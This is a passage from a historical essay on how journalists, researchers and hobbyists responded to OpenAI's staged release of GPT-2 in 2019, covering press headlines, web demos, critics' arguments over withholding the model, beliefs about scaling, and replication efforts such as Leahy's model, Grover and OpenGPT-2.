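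It presented this as a reason not to be excited. The writer thought the proper headline would have been that OpenAI had improved its model for generating text. On the forum MetaFilter, a reader of OpenAI's announcement responded similarly, finding it "somewhat depressing" that there was no big new idea, only a relatively simple network. Both understood that GPT-2 owed little to new ideas, but neither concluded that much larger models would be worth building, as someone who accepted the investment claim would have done.

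### Whether the withholding became the story

The Next Web complained mainly that coverage had immediately focused on OpenAI's decision to withhold the model, and that few outlets had reported on the research straightforwardly. It partly blamed OpenAI for sending journalists an email half about the model and half about the ethics of releasing such systems in general.

The headlines mostly support this. Twelve headlines on the February announcement, chosen no more systematically than the five reports, divide as follows:

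- Six are about the withholding. Besides the headlines in The Independent and TechCentral.ie, they include Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator*, which continues "That's Too Dangerous to Release", and TechRadar's *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release*. BetaNews wrote that the model "may be" too dangerous. The sixth is The Star's *Researchers keeps wraps on automatic text generator to prevent misuse* (2019).
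- Three are about misuse but do not mention the withholding, namely those in MIT Technology Review, Axios and Fortune.
- Three are mainly about what the model could do. Futurism called it amazing, VentureBeat reported record results on language tests, and The Verge listed writing and translating before it got to slander.

No editor put the model's size in any of the twelve.

Some of the opening paragraphs were also misleading. Gizmodo told readers that OpenAI had decided to "pump the brakes on the research" while it explored the possible damage. OpenAI had held back a release, but it planned to continue the research and was still recruiting people to work on language models. The Star wrote that the researchers were keeping details private, although they had published a technical paper on how the model worked.

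The headlines support The Next Web's view better than the articles do, and its writer conceded that most of the reporting was "quite deep". Axios gave one sentence to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model and promised to return to it the following week. Kahn mentioned the decision only at the end. These reports were mainly about fake news and used the decision as evidence that the danger was real.

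Vincent's article is the best counterexample, because it explains the research and its limits in some detail. It opens with a persuasive essay that GPT-2 wrote against recycling, then quotes Dario Amodei, OpenAI's research director, as saying that the model wrote that well only a small fraction of the time. Vincent considered the model's flexibility more impressive than its fluency, and he explained zero-shot testing to a general audience. He also explained that a program trained only to predict words could translate a little French because its training pages happened to contain sentences that quoted a French phrase and gave the English.

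He also interviewed outsiders. Jeremy Howard, who had developed similar programs, said that GPT-2 showed you could build something that seemed to understand a lot about the world "just by having it read". Ani Kembhavi of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence called text prediction an "uber-task", because a program that could answer any question in text could in principle do anything. But he expected specialised systems to keep their advantage for now, and pointed out that a zero-shot score of 56% would not look good in the real world.

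These passages come closer to the strong claim than anything else in the five reports, because they suggest how predicting text could lead to general ability. But they focus on what the model learns to do and hardly mention its size. A careful reader of the best article on GPT-2 would have concluded that training a program on web text gives it many skills, but would have had to infer that a bigger program might learn more of them.

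In August, an MIT Technology Review headline announced the "largest version yet" of GPT-2. The article gave the size of each release as a share of the full model, from 8% in February to half in August. The staged release seems to have encouraged this attention to size, because it gave journalists a reason to write about GPT-2 several times and made size the obvious way to tell the versions apart. The headline also called the model "fake-news-spewing", which implied that larger versions were more dangerous.

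Coverage of the November release returned to the idea that GPT-2 was too dangerous. The Verge had published the most careful report in February, but its November headline, preserved in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous*, described the model by what OpenAI had supposedly said about it.

Journalists thought the decision had brought OpenAI attention. MIT Technology Review wrote in August that the laboratory had "catapulted itself into the public eye" with a model so good at producing fake news that the laboratory had decided not to release it. The next year, The Next Web's *OpenAI's new text generator writes sad poems and corrects lousy grammar* (2020) recalled that the alarm had generated "a lot of helpful hype" for GPT-2. By then size was part of the coverage, though the article reported that GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as GPT-2, when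 the true figure is more than a hundred. These journalists knew how their own trade had responded to the decision, but their accounts don't show that people agreed about why GPT-2 worked.

### Trying GPT-2 on the web

People who distrusted the headlines could soon try GPT-2 themselves. The machine learning engineer Adam King built a website called Talk to Transformer, where a visitor typed the start of a text and GPT-2 continued it. Digital Trends reported that the site ran the medium-sized model that OpenAI had released on 3 May, which was then counted as having 345 million parameters.

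King told visitors how large the model was and that the small and medium versions "aren't as coherent" as the one OpenAI was keeping back. He said he would probably run the full model if OpenAI released it. His visitors therefore got the modest claim and a working example, more than most newspaper readers got. But they had to take the comparison on trust because they could not try the full model.

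Other programmers built similar tools. Text Synth, a website by Fabrice Bellard, was running GPT-2 by July, when the medium-sized model was the largest OpenAI had released. According to an archived description of the site found by the programmer Simon Willison, it used four cores of an ordinary server processor instead of the graphics chips that usually run such models, and it produced 40 words a second for a single user. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, offered a site called Write With Transformer, which suggested ways to continue a user's text, as a screenshot in Wikipedia's *GPT-2* shows.

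In March, Sebastian Gehrmann and other researchers at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and Harvard released a tool for spotting synthetic text, built on the smallest GPT-2. It highlights surprising words because a passage with few of them probably came from a language model. MIT Technology Review observed that OpenAI's decision had sped up researchers' discussion of how to detect such text. In December, after OpenAI had released the full GPT-2, Nick Walton used it in a new version of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that continues the story each time the player types something.

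The staged release limited what people could learn about scale from most of these tools. A visitor to Talk to Transformer in June was using a version with less than a quarter of the full model's parameters. It scored somewhat lower on tests than the full model, so it gave a fair but slightly unflattering idea of GPT-2. Only someone who came back after each release and remembered how the previous version had done could have noticed the effect of size at first hand.

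Even so, using the model could persuade people in a way that reading about it had not. In February, The Next Web had called GPT-2 "impressive, not terrifying". After OpenAI released an update, a writer for the site tried the model and claimed to be "legitimately terrified", because it worked incredibly well and people would use it to manipulate the public. This is some evidence that using the model was persuasive in itself, but it is imperfect because anyone who followed technology news had already heard that GPT-2 was dangerous before trying it.

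Others simply enjoyed GPT-2. The scholar Dan Cohen had it write about the Dashwoods, the family in Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*, and it gave them four children named John, Sarah, John and Mary. He found the prose a bit dull but a major advance on earlier text generators. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thought the "too dangerous to release" headline overwrought, but she was struck by how much better GPT-2 wrote than an older program called Stu-Bot. She likened the difference to that between a dripping tap and Niagara Falls.

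In October 2019 *The New Yorker* published an article by John Seabrook about predictive text, with buttons that showed how GPT-2 would have continued his writing. The linguist Mark Liberman responded in Language Log's *Danger* (2019). He argued that AI researchers had learned decades earlier not to evaluate a system by demonstration, because people read too much into a machine's behaviour and anyone who wants to show how good a system is will keep the successes and discard the failures.

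This objection applies less to public tools, since users choose their own prompts and see the failures too. But the examples that spread furthest were not typical. Cohen wrote that by then the web was filled with GPT-2's output, and that the weird examples were the most interesting.

GPT-2's parameter count also did little to change the mind of a sceptical expert like Liberman. In his article, he quoted OpenAI's account of how much larger GPT-2 was than its predecessor and agreed that the model was impressive and useful, but he did not think Seabrook needed to worry about being replaced by GPT-2, "or even GPT-3 or GPT-4". One reason was that the best AI systems did badly on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of whether a program can resolve ambiguous sentences. VentureBeat had reported in February that the largest GPT-2 had just set records on this test and others.

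## How researchers responded

Specialists in language processing began criticising OpenAI on Twitter on the day of the announcement. Many of them trained language models themselves and did not rely on newspapers to understand GPT-2. Packt Hub, a site for programmers, reprinted some of the early tweets. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also led machine learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, told Jack Clark that OpenAI was doing the "opposite of open". She accused it of spreading fear, obstructing reproduction of its work and behaving as if nobody else were studying such models. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech called it a "win-win-win" for OpenAI. He said that the work was good, that withholding the model made it seem more important while preventing replication, and that OpenAI got to talk about saving the world.

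Eric Jang, then a researcher at Google, thought OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model would be worthwhile even if it only got researchers talking about malicious uses of AI. But Howard (2019), writing the day after the announcement in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, judged that academics in the field had reacted mostly negatively. They were saying that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to keep it back except to generate hype.

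### Was the work new?

Zachary Lipton, who taught machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, called GPT-2's results "interesting but not surprising" in his blog post *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. He would have expected similar work within a month or two from any of tens of equally strong laboratories. Training large language models and adapting them to other tasks already took up a huge share of research on language. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had released ELMo in 2018, and Google had followed with BERT. In December 2018 a Google team had trained a transformer on piano music, and Lipton, a musician, was taken aback by how well the pieces held together.

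Lipton could not see what keeping OpenAI's technology private achieved if it was much like everyone else's. He had nonetheless considered synthetic text a risk since 2015, when he trained an older kind of network to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. A reader called Kaj replied that OpenAI had already answered this objection by saying that it wanted to gain time and start a discussion. Lipton responded that OpenAI had tried to address the objection but not convincingly, and that a publicity stunt was a poor way to open a serious debate.

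Howard agreed with the critics that GPT-2 involved no real leap in its algorithms, but he thought they had missed the point, because the hard part of developing a technology is often showing that a problem can be solved at all. He had been warning about the misuse of such models for some time, and he thought the wider community took notice only when OpenAI showed what they could do. He attributed this to the demonstration, and OpenAI could have shown the same samples while releasing everything.

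Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, tried to settle the matter with test scores in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. Besides LAMBADA, he looked at WikiText-103, a test made from good Wikipedia articles. Transformer-XL, a smaller model trained on Wikipedia text for the purpose, held the record with a perplexity of 18.3. GPT-2 beat it with 17.48 and no such training, although some of the test text overlapped with its training data. Zelikman was impressed that a general model had beaten a specialized one.

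The same results are weaker evidence for the value of size. OpenAI's technical paper reports a perplexity of about 22 on this test for the 762-million-parameter GPT-2, so only the full model beat the specialist, and only narrowly. A laboratory that cared only about Wikipedia could have got nearly the same result from a much smaller model.

### Did withholding protect anyone?

Zelikman was answering *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient by Hugh Zhang, a researcher in Stanford's language-processing group. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as faked video. Knowing about nuclear weapons does not protect anyone from fallout, so governments have to restrict the materials and the knowledge. A deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know what it can do, so Zhang wanted to make its abilities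 as public as possible. His example was Photoshop. Stalin's regime could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, but schoolchildren now edit pictures and society has come to little harm. Zhang expected people to become similarly sceptical of synthetic text.

Zelikman doubted that the comparison held, because photographs have never been people's main way of communicating, whereas almost all communication depends on language. He worried most about astroturfing, the faking of popular support. During an American dispute over internet regulation, somebody had submitted masses of fake public comments, which were easy to spot because their wording was nearly identical. GPT-2 could write any number of differently worded comments. He considered ways a forum might adapt, such as verifying every user, trusting only known contacts or demanding longer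 posts, but thought each either had drawbacks or would work only temporarily.

This reply is convincing about the harm but deals less with whether withholding the model would prevent it. Zelikman himself expected someone to put a comparable model online within a few months, and conceded that the corporations and governments with the most to gain could build their own.

Howard estimated the cost of training GPT-2 from what OpenAI had used for GPT, which was eight graphics processors for a month. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed that training it in a month would take 80 processors, which would cost around $50,000 to rent, or perhaps twice that after some trial and error. A more patient group could buy eight processors and train for ten months, for about $20,000 in total. These were guesses from outside the company, and they assumed that better algorithms would make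 up for any extra training the larger model needed. A cost of $100,000 would deter small organisations that might otherwise study the model or build defences against it, but not a foreign government that wanted to influence an election, which Howard considered the likeliest serious misuse.

Howard still saw some value in a delay. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw is supposed to help others prepare before publishing the details. An attack that comes without such warning is called a zero-day attack, and he did not want AI researchers to treat the equivalent as normal. He ended without a verdict, saying, "Frankly, I don't know."

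Critics also defended openness for the sake of science. In a tweet that Packt Hub reprinted, Chip Huyen, who worked in machine learning, asked whether researchers really had to sacrifice transparency for safety. Zhang thought nobody would question GPT-2's results, because OpenAI had earned its reputation with earlier open work, but he worried that if other laboratories followed its example, outsiders would have no way to catch false claims. He also feared losing a culture in which anyone could build on the latest research by copying a repository and renting a processor for a few cents an hour.

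Each side's prediction about copying weakened its own case. Lipton thought tens of laboratories could do the same work within a month or two, and Zelikman thought copies would appear within months. If they were right, withholding one model would neither hinder science much nor be much of a safeguard. The remaining dispute was over the precedent, on which the two Gradient essays were closer than their titles suggest. Zhang could accept a short delay if OpenAI named a release date. Zelikman, who thanked Zhang for comments on his draft, wanted OpenAI to share the model with some non-profit institutions under contract, and would have favoured a fixed delay if he had believed that lawmakers and researchers would use the time.

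### Did the warning inflate the result?

Lipton thought that both OpenAI and its accusers were partly right. OpenAI's staff often talked about AI falling into the wrong hands, and the fake articles might really have alarmed them. But he thought the company habitually used its blog to publicise immature work, often by playing up its importance for safety. He recalled that it had once got *New York Times* coverage for the unsurprising finding that a system trained towards the wrong goal learns the wrong behaviour. Lipton also blamed news organisations, which needed a constant supply of AI stories and could rely on famous laboratories' blogs for them.

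Zhang made a more specific complaint about the samples. OpenAI's best-known example continued a human-written prompt about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 gave the animals a distinctive horn, then called them four-horned in the next sentence. Zhang pointed out that OpenAI had chosen both the prompt and the best of several attempts, and that an absurd prompt makes absurd sentences look appropriate. He also reported similar faults in samples that nobody had selected. After Alec Radford told him that he had linked to the wrong page of samples, Zhang added a correction saying that the raw samples were much closer to the selected stories.

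That correction weakens the charge that OpenAI had misrepresented the model's writing, but it does not address Riedl's point that secrecy made the model seem more important. If Riedl was right, withholding GPT-2 raised some people's opinion of it, but they could think highly of the model without believing in scale. People usually keep a thing secret because it has some special ingredient, and someone who assumed that OpenAI had one would have credited it for GPT-2's success. The critics were the ones who insisted that OpenAI had no such ingredient and had only used more data and computing power.

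### "Only" a larger model

Critics who called GPT-2 only a larger model were conceding the modest claim, as Zelikman noticed at the time. He wrote that language specialists mostly objected that the algorithm was familiar and that the improvement came from data and computing power, not that the model performed poorly. Lipton granted that GPT-2 often outperformed earlier approaches and that its text seemed to hold together for longer. Zhang called its writing "a cut above" that of any other text generator he had seen.

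Researchers could concede all this and still think it unimportant because, as Howard observed, publishing in the field depends largely on specific technical innovations, and making a known design bigger is not one. Few university groups could have afforded to compete on size anyway. "Only larger" was therefore a fair judgment of GPT-2's inventiveness but a much weaker one of its importance, because a cheap and reliable way to improve a system matters whether or not it is clever.

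Zhang had a better reason for doubting that size explained so much. BERT reads the text on both sides of a missing word, while GPT and GPT-2 read only what comes before. Google had compared the two approaches in models of the same size, and BERT's did better, so design mattered independently of size. OpenAI had not published a comparable test of GPT-2 against other designs. Its four models showed that more parameters helped within one design, but a better design might have achieved as much with fewer. The objection is limited, since BERT was not built to write long passages and could not easily have competed with GPT-2 at that.

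The quarrel probably publicised scale to some people and discredited it for others. A doctoral student choosing a subject would have learned that senior researchers regarded a bigger model as ordinary work, promoted by a company they accused of hype. An executive with a large computing budget could have drawn the opposite lesson from the same complaints. Rivals might have struggled to match GPT-2 if it had depended on a brilliant new idea, but the critics said it needed only known methods and money, and Howard had estimated how much.

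The quarrel probably didn't change many specialists' minds about the modest claim, because they already accepted it. Lipton described GPT-2 as a step along a path the whole community was already on. Zhang's essay likewise begins with researchers training "increasingly large language models". The specialists were arguing about how much credit and attention a larger model deserved.

The critics said almost nothing about the investment claim. Neither Lipton nor Zhang predicted what a model a hundred times larger would do, or argued that the gains would stop. Zelikman came closest, writing that GPT-2 did not seem to plateau, so further improvement was probably possible, and that more data and a few tweaks might let a similar model write convincing long pieces. But these were passing remarks in an essay about misuse, and he did not estimate how much a larger model would gain. The argument over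 OpenAI's conduct probably drew attention away from this question, though a full release might not have prompted anyone to ask it either. In *Scaling hypothesis*, Gwern recalls that GPT-3 met with "remarkably little interest from researchers" when it appeared in 2020.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of neural networks, granted much of the modest claim. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in early 2020, he wrote that GPT-2 worked remarkably well in many ways, and that building a system able to digest data on the scale of the internet was a feat in itself. But he disputed how much this showed about intelligence. A critic like Marcus could see larger models write better and still not find the strong claim any more convincing.

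### Who expected more from scale

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the widely read blog Slate Star Codex, was one of the most enthusiastic early commentators. In *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, written the week after the announcement, he discussed samples of GPT-2's writing. The prompt for one sample sent Legolas and Gimli, two characters from *The Lord of the Rings*, into battle against orcs. GPT-2's continuation added Aragorn, Gandalf and the Ring, none of which the prompt had mentioned, but was inconsistent about whether there was one ring or two. Alexander concluded that a program cannot model language without also modelling the world to some extent. He thought that the brain also works largely by prediction, and compared GPT-2's stories to dreams.

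A machine learning researcher wrote to Scott Alexander to object that GPT-2 was a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blended up the internet and served it back. Alexander replied in a post, *GPT-2 as step toward general intelligence*, that people do the same thing but blend more finely. The SSC Podcast (2019) released a recording of the post on 21 February. Alexander stressed that by learning to predict text, GPT-2 had picked up skills nobody had taught it, such as counting to five, matching words to acronyms and writing verse.

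Alexander then imagined giving a similar program nearly infinite data and computing power and prompting it with "P ≠ NP", a famous unproved statement in mathematics. He reasoned that to predict the next step of any proof well enough, the program would need something like a model of mathematics, which would let it continue from the prompt until it had written a proof. He thought intelligence was simply what this kind of pattern matching becomes at a high enough level.

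This comes close to the strong claim, since the imagined program differs from GPT-2 mainly in its data and computing power. It does little to support the investment claim, because nobody can buy nearly infinite computing power, and the thought experiment does not show what ten or a hundred times more would achieve. Alexander based his argument on GPT-2's samples and untaught skills, so it would have been the same if OpenAI had released the full model on the first day.

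*Implications of GPT-2*, a post on LessWrong, gives similar reasons. Its author was so impressed by GPT-2 that they would not have been surprised if a future version helped solve AI safety. They reasoned that a good enough language model could write one side of a conversation so convincingly that a judge would take it for a person, and could then stand in for a group of safety researchers. The post does not mention OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model.

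A sceptic replied that GPT-2 probably could not sort the list 3, 1, 2, 2, and later predicted that it would get the median of five small numbers wrong at least a fifth of the time. Another reader pointed to GPT-2's reading comprehension scores, and reported that the small public model continued such lists in the right format, with the numbers somewhat more sorted than not. OpenAI had withheld the full model, so neither could run a test on it that might have persuaded someone.

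OpenAI's decision affected Zelikman's opinion on withholding models. He had consistently favoured releasing them, and said that the decision had usefully challenged that intuition. When he wrote about further improvement, he cited GPT-2's results and the effect of more data, and never mentioned OpenAI's secrecy. Gwern accepted the investment claim only in 2020, because of GPT-3, so he does not count as a convert from the time of the staged release.

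None of these people cited the decision to withhold GPT-2 as a reason to expect more from larger models. But people explaining a belief may not mention how they came across the evidence. Someone who read that a model was being withheld as dangerous, looked up the samples and was amazed by them would naturally cite the samples. The attention hazard Bostrom describes would work this way, so there would be little sign of it in what people wrote.

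A reader called Bruce, who directed a health communication centre at Northwestern University, commented under Lipton's post. He had published on machine learning in the 1980s before moving to other subjects, and had not known that programs could now write such long and coherent passages. He admitted that he had fallen for the hype to some extent, and thanked Lipton for bringing him back to reality. The publicity had evidently brought GPT-2 to the attention of someone who no longer followed the field closely. He said he had learned how well programs could write, but he did not mention the size of the model.

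### Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

On 13 March 2019, four weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn by trial and error), published a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that over 70 years of AI research, building human knowledge into programs had repeatedly helped for a while, until simpler, more general methods did better by using more computing power. He called the lesson bitter because researchers had been reluctant to learn it.

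People who believe in scale often cite Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which was published a month after GPT-2 was announced but does not mention GPT-2 or OpenAI. Sutton argues that general methods that use more computation eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge, and he attributes this to the falling price of computation. His examples come from chess, where Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, and from Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He credits search, in which a program works through many possible moves, as much as learning, and he does not say that one kind of network will keep improving as it grows.

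Sutton's essay appeared a month after GPT-2, but the timing is not evidence that GPT-2 prompted it, let alone OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. Sutton may well have heard about GPT-2 by then, as most people in the field had, but he could have written every line of the essay without it.

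## Attempts to reproduce the withheld model

Jack Clark came to think that OpenAI's slow release had backfired by provoking people to copy GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI had hoped that withholding the weights would keep the number of copies small for a while. The decision could have done both, attracting some people to the project and slowing others down. The copies also bear on belief in scale, because anyone who retrains a model from scratch learns how much its size adds to the cost of training and to its performance. Three attempts are well enough documented to show who made them, why, and how close they came to the original.

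### Connor Leahy's model

Connor Leahy was a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had never worked with a transformer. In April and May 2019 he trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, as he describes in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. OpenAI had not published its training text, so he collected his own from pages linked on Reddit. Google lent him TPUs, its chips for training neural networks, through the TensorFlow Research Cloud, a free programme for researchers. Whenever he ran short of computing power, he mentioned it to the programme's staff, and to his surprise they usually gave him more. The final run took about a week on a machine he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's. He estimated he had spent 200 hours on the project and €600 to €800 on other cloud services.

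Leahy, an undergraduate, published his code and two smaller models. One was slightly larger than the 345-million-parameter version that OpenAI had just released, making it for a time the largest GPT-2 that anyone could download. On 6 June he announced that he would release the full-size model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. His plan was a direct response to OpenAI's decision to withhold its model, which he disagreed with. He argued in a long essay that access to the technology might help people come to terms with misinformation online.

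The model turned out to be poor. *Addendum*, a short post Leahy published a week later, gives its perplexity on LAMBADA as 109.47, against 8.63 for the full GPT-2 and 35.13 for OpenAI's smallest model. On two other tests, his model's perplexity was more than twice and more than five times that of the full GPT-2. He had made several beginner's mistakes in his first evaluation, such as letting test data mix with training data, and he learned how weak the model was only with OpenAI's help. He thought it was probably less dangerous than the smallest GPT-2.

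Leahy's model had as many parameters as GPT-2 and was trained with at least as much hardware, but it did worse than a model one-twelfth its size. Leahy, who was outside OpenAI, had to guess the training settings. He used a different method of adjusting the parameters, because the usual one needed more memory than his chips had, and trained the model on a higher proportion of long documents. He believed he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix. His failure suggests that OpenAI gained some time by withholding its training code as well as the weights.

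On 13 June, Leahy (2019) announced in the post "The Hacker Learns to Trust" that he would not release the model. He had talked for an hour with Clark, Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu of OpenAI, which left him grateful for their openness but unconvinced. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research organisation in California, then persuaded him with an argument that had little to do with GPT-2. Shlegeris argued that somebody would someday build something truly dangerous, and that by then researchers would need to be used to letting one another delay a release without ridicule or damage to their careers. Leahy still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself.

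Leahy said that learning that his attempt had failed made him, if anything, more willing to release the model, since most of the safety concerns no longer applied. He still withheld it, and called that decision mostly symbolic. He saw one remaining practical risk, which was that someone could save computing power by starting from his weights and training them into a better model.

### Grover

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes Grover, a model that writes news articles. A user supplies some of the headline, publication, date and author, and Grover writes the rest. The researchers, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used GPT-2's design and trained models at three of its four sizes (124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion parameters). They trained on 120 gigabytes of news from about 5,000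 sites, three times as much text as OpenAI had used. Training the largest model took two weeks on 256 TPU cores, which they priced at $25,000, and gathering the text cost another $10,000.

Zellers and colleagues tested Grover on articles from April 2019, published after its training text ended. The two smaller Grovers had perplexities more than five points lower than those of GPT-2 models of the same sizes. The researchers thought this might be because GPT-2 was also trained on pages that weren't news, so the result doesn't show that Grover was the better model in general. They couldn't run the comparison at full size because OpenAI was still withholding the largest GPT-2. Paid readers rated human-written propaganda at 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness. When the largest Grover rewrote it, the rating rose to 2.42.

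In a footnote, Zellers and colleagues thank OpenAI for drawing attention to machine-written disinformation through its staged release. This is unusually direct evidence of the kind of attention hazard Bostrom describes, though they did not mention scale. They also had a technical reason to build their own model, Grover, because existing generators were hard to steer and a propagandist would need to control the message. A full release of GPT-2 would not have met that need. If OpenAI had published everything, Grover might have been different, perhaps a version of GPT-2 with further training on news, but something like it would probably have existed.

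The Grover results still gave readers a reason to care about size, because the side with the larger model had the advantage. The largest Grover, used as a detector, correctly classified 98.7% of articles when the synthetic ones came from the middle-sized model. When the middle-sized model had to detect the largest model's articles, its accuracy was 79.5%, where guessing would get 50%. Rowan Zellers, who had trained such models himself, went further in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He argued that the real danger was not research prototypes but the "even bigger models" that well-funded adversaries could afford to train. His argument combines the modest claim with a forecast, but it falls short of the investment claim because he did not estimate how much better a bigger model would be.

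Zellers and his colleagues published the code and the smaller Grover models, and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied for it. Zellers wrote that OpenAI's release experiment had partly inspired this, but he criticised OpenAI for showing its best model to journalists while researchers working on defences got a weaker one. In an experiment, Grover recognised its own articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best alternative. Zellers therefore argued for sharing generators, since a laboratory that kept one private would also keep the best detector from people who needed it. In September 2019 the team let anyone download the largest model, reasoning that other large models were public by then and that little harm would follow.

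### OpenGPT-2

The clearest case of someone copying GPT-2 because it was withheld came from Brown University in August 2019. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen were master's students with no experience of language modelling. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues explain that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to reproduce, and that they wanted to show it was not. They also borrowed Zellers's argument that detecting synthetic text requires strong generators. They released the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a web page where people could use it.

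The students estimated that training would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, the same as Jeremy Howard's guess from February. They didn't pay this because Google's research programme had lent them the hardware, as it had to Leahy. Like OpenAI, they collected pages linked from Reddit and removed Wikipedia pages and duplicates. They also dropped documents of fewer than 128 words or word fragments, which tended to be incoherent.

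They reported that the model's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most tests. Their published sample is less impressive. They prompted the model to continue an attack on recycling. The continuation begins by calling recycling a waste of time, money and energy, but ends by inviting readers to join "the world's largest recycling network".

The two students succeeded where Leahy had failed, and Grover may well be the reason. Gokaslan and colleagues adapted Grover's code and kept most of its training settings, so they had far less to guess. OpenAI had kept its training code private, but Grover's developers, who shared many of OpenAI's worries, had published code for the same design. Gokaslan's group tried several times to ask Radford and his co-authors about details and got no answer, whereas OpenAI had contacted Leahy almost immediately after he announced his plan.

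They also released their training text as OpenWebText. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people praised the dataset at first, and interest grew again when chatbots became popular. OpenAI's decision to withhold its data had prompted outsiders to build a public substitute, which remained useful long after people stopped needing a copy of GPT-2.

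### How many copies, and how long they took

In August, shortly before OpenGPT-2 appeared, OpenAI counted more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Other organisations had built systems that could train a full-size model or had discussed how to train larger ones, and Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters.

OpenAI did not name the five groups or explain what it counted as a replication. If it included Leahy, one of the copies was worse than the smallest GPT-2. The count could be too low, since OpenAI could include only the groups it knew about. It said that conversations with such groups were difficult because they involved proprietary systems, and that it was often unclear whom to approach.

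Most of these groups kept quiet, which suggests that they wanted the model, or practice in building such models, for their own purposes. Someone who copies a model in protest needs an audience, as Gokaslan and Cohen did. Many of these groups would probably have trained large language models anyway. Some may have done so only because they could not download GPT-2, in which case their models would also be a result of the withholding, though not a protest against it.

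People also retrained GPT-2 after OpenAI had released all of it. *Best Practices for Finetuning Large Transformer Language models* (bkkaggle, 2020) describes training the smallest version as a baseline for a more efficient design, again on TPUs from Google's programme. With about an eighth of OpenAI's training steps, the copy reached a perplexity of 21 on OpenWebText, compared with 17 for the original. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) links to Andrej Karpathy's instructions for retraining the model on a single rented server. OpenAI was no longer withholding GPT-2, so these people had nothing to protest. Copying a well-known model is a good way to learn how it works, and that is enough to explain some of the copying in 2019.

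Critics had predicted copies within months, and six months passed before the public could download a model of GPT-2's full size. Part of the delay came from technical difficulty, as Leahy's failure shows. But the Grover team had a good 1.5-billion-parameter model by June and chose to share it only with researchers. Some of the delay therefore came from OpenAI's argument for caution, apart from any delay OpenAI caused by keeping its own weights private.

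Other companies also followed OpenAI's example and withheld their larger models. In May, Hugging Face released a demonstration chatbot based on GPT-2, discussed the ethics of publishing it, and decided not to release its large model. In August, the Israeli company AI21 Labs announced a text generator called HAIM but released only a 345-million-parameter version, which it described as equivalent in size to the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. OpenAI presented these cases as evidence that laboratories could coordinate.

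These companies used parameter counts to decide which models were safe to publish, whether or not this improved safety. AI21 Labs in effect treated the size of the largest public model as a limit, which makes sense only if larger models are more capable. The release policy helped make this modest claim part of how some laboratories operated. They probably believed it already, because each had trained models of several sizes. Holding back a larger model did not commit anyone to building one a hundred times larger.

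AVID (2023), a database of failures and vulnerabilities in AI systems, lists the Brown copy as proof that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have reproduced GPT-2 before its release. The copy does show that this was feasible, but Leahy and the Brown students both used hardware that Google had lent them for research, and a bad actor would have had to pay for it or lie to get it. Still, Solaiman and colleagues conceded in their November report that once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions, secrecy could not stop a motivated group.

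Withholding GPT-2 seems to have provoked OpenGPT-2 and Leahy's plan to publish, and to have influenced the subject and release of Grover. It probably made little difference to laboratories that were already training large models, and it delayed a good public copy by a few months. Clark's view that it backfired fits the Brown students best, but they published their copy less than three months before OpenAI released the original.

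### From Leahy's copy to EleutherAI

A year after deciding not to release his model, Leahy helped found EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who set out to build a public version of GPT-3. If withholding GPT-2 led to EleutherAI, it had a much larger effect than the three copies suggest. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) says that the group began in July 2020 and that most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They wanted the public to be able to use and examine a model as capable as GPT-3, so that its dangers would not stay "behind closed doors".

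The group's own history, which EleutherAI (2021) published on its first anniversary, begins with GPT-3. In it, the group jokes that the whole field was unimpressed except for a small band of nerds holding out against the "scaling-deniers". On a chat server run by the programmer Shawn Presser, a member with "a history of getting into trouble building large models", evidently Leahy, had seen a paper that made training even larger ones seem almost possible. Another member urged him to try it in earnest. They started because Leahy still had plenty of TPUs from Google, left over from what the group calls his "GPT-2 misadventures". They did not expect to get very far.

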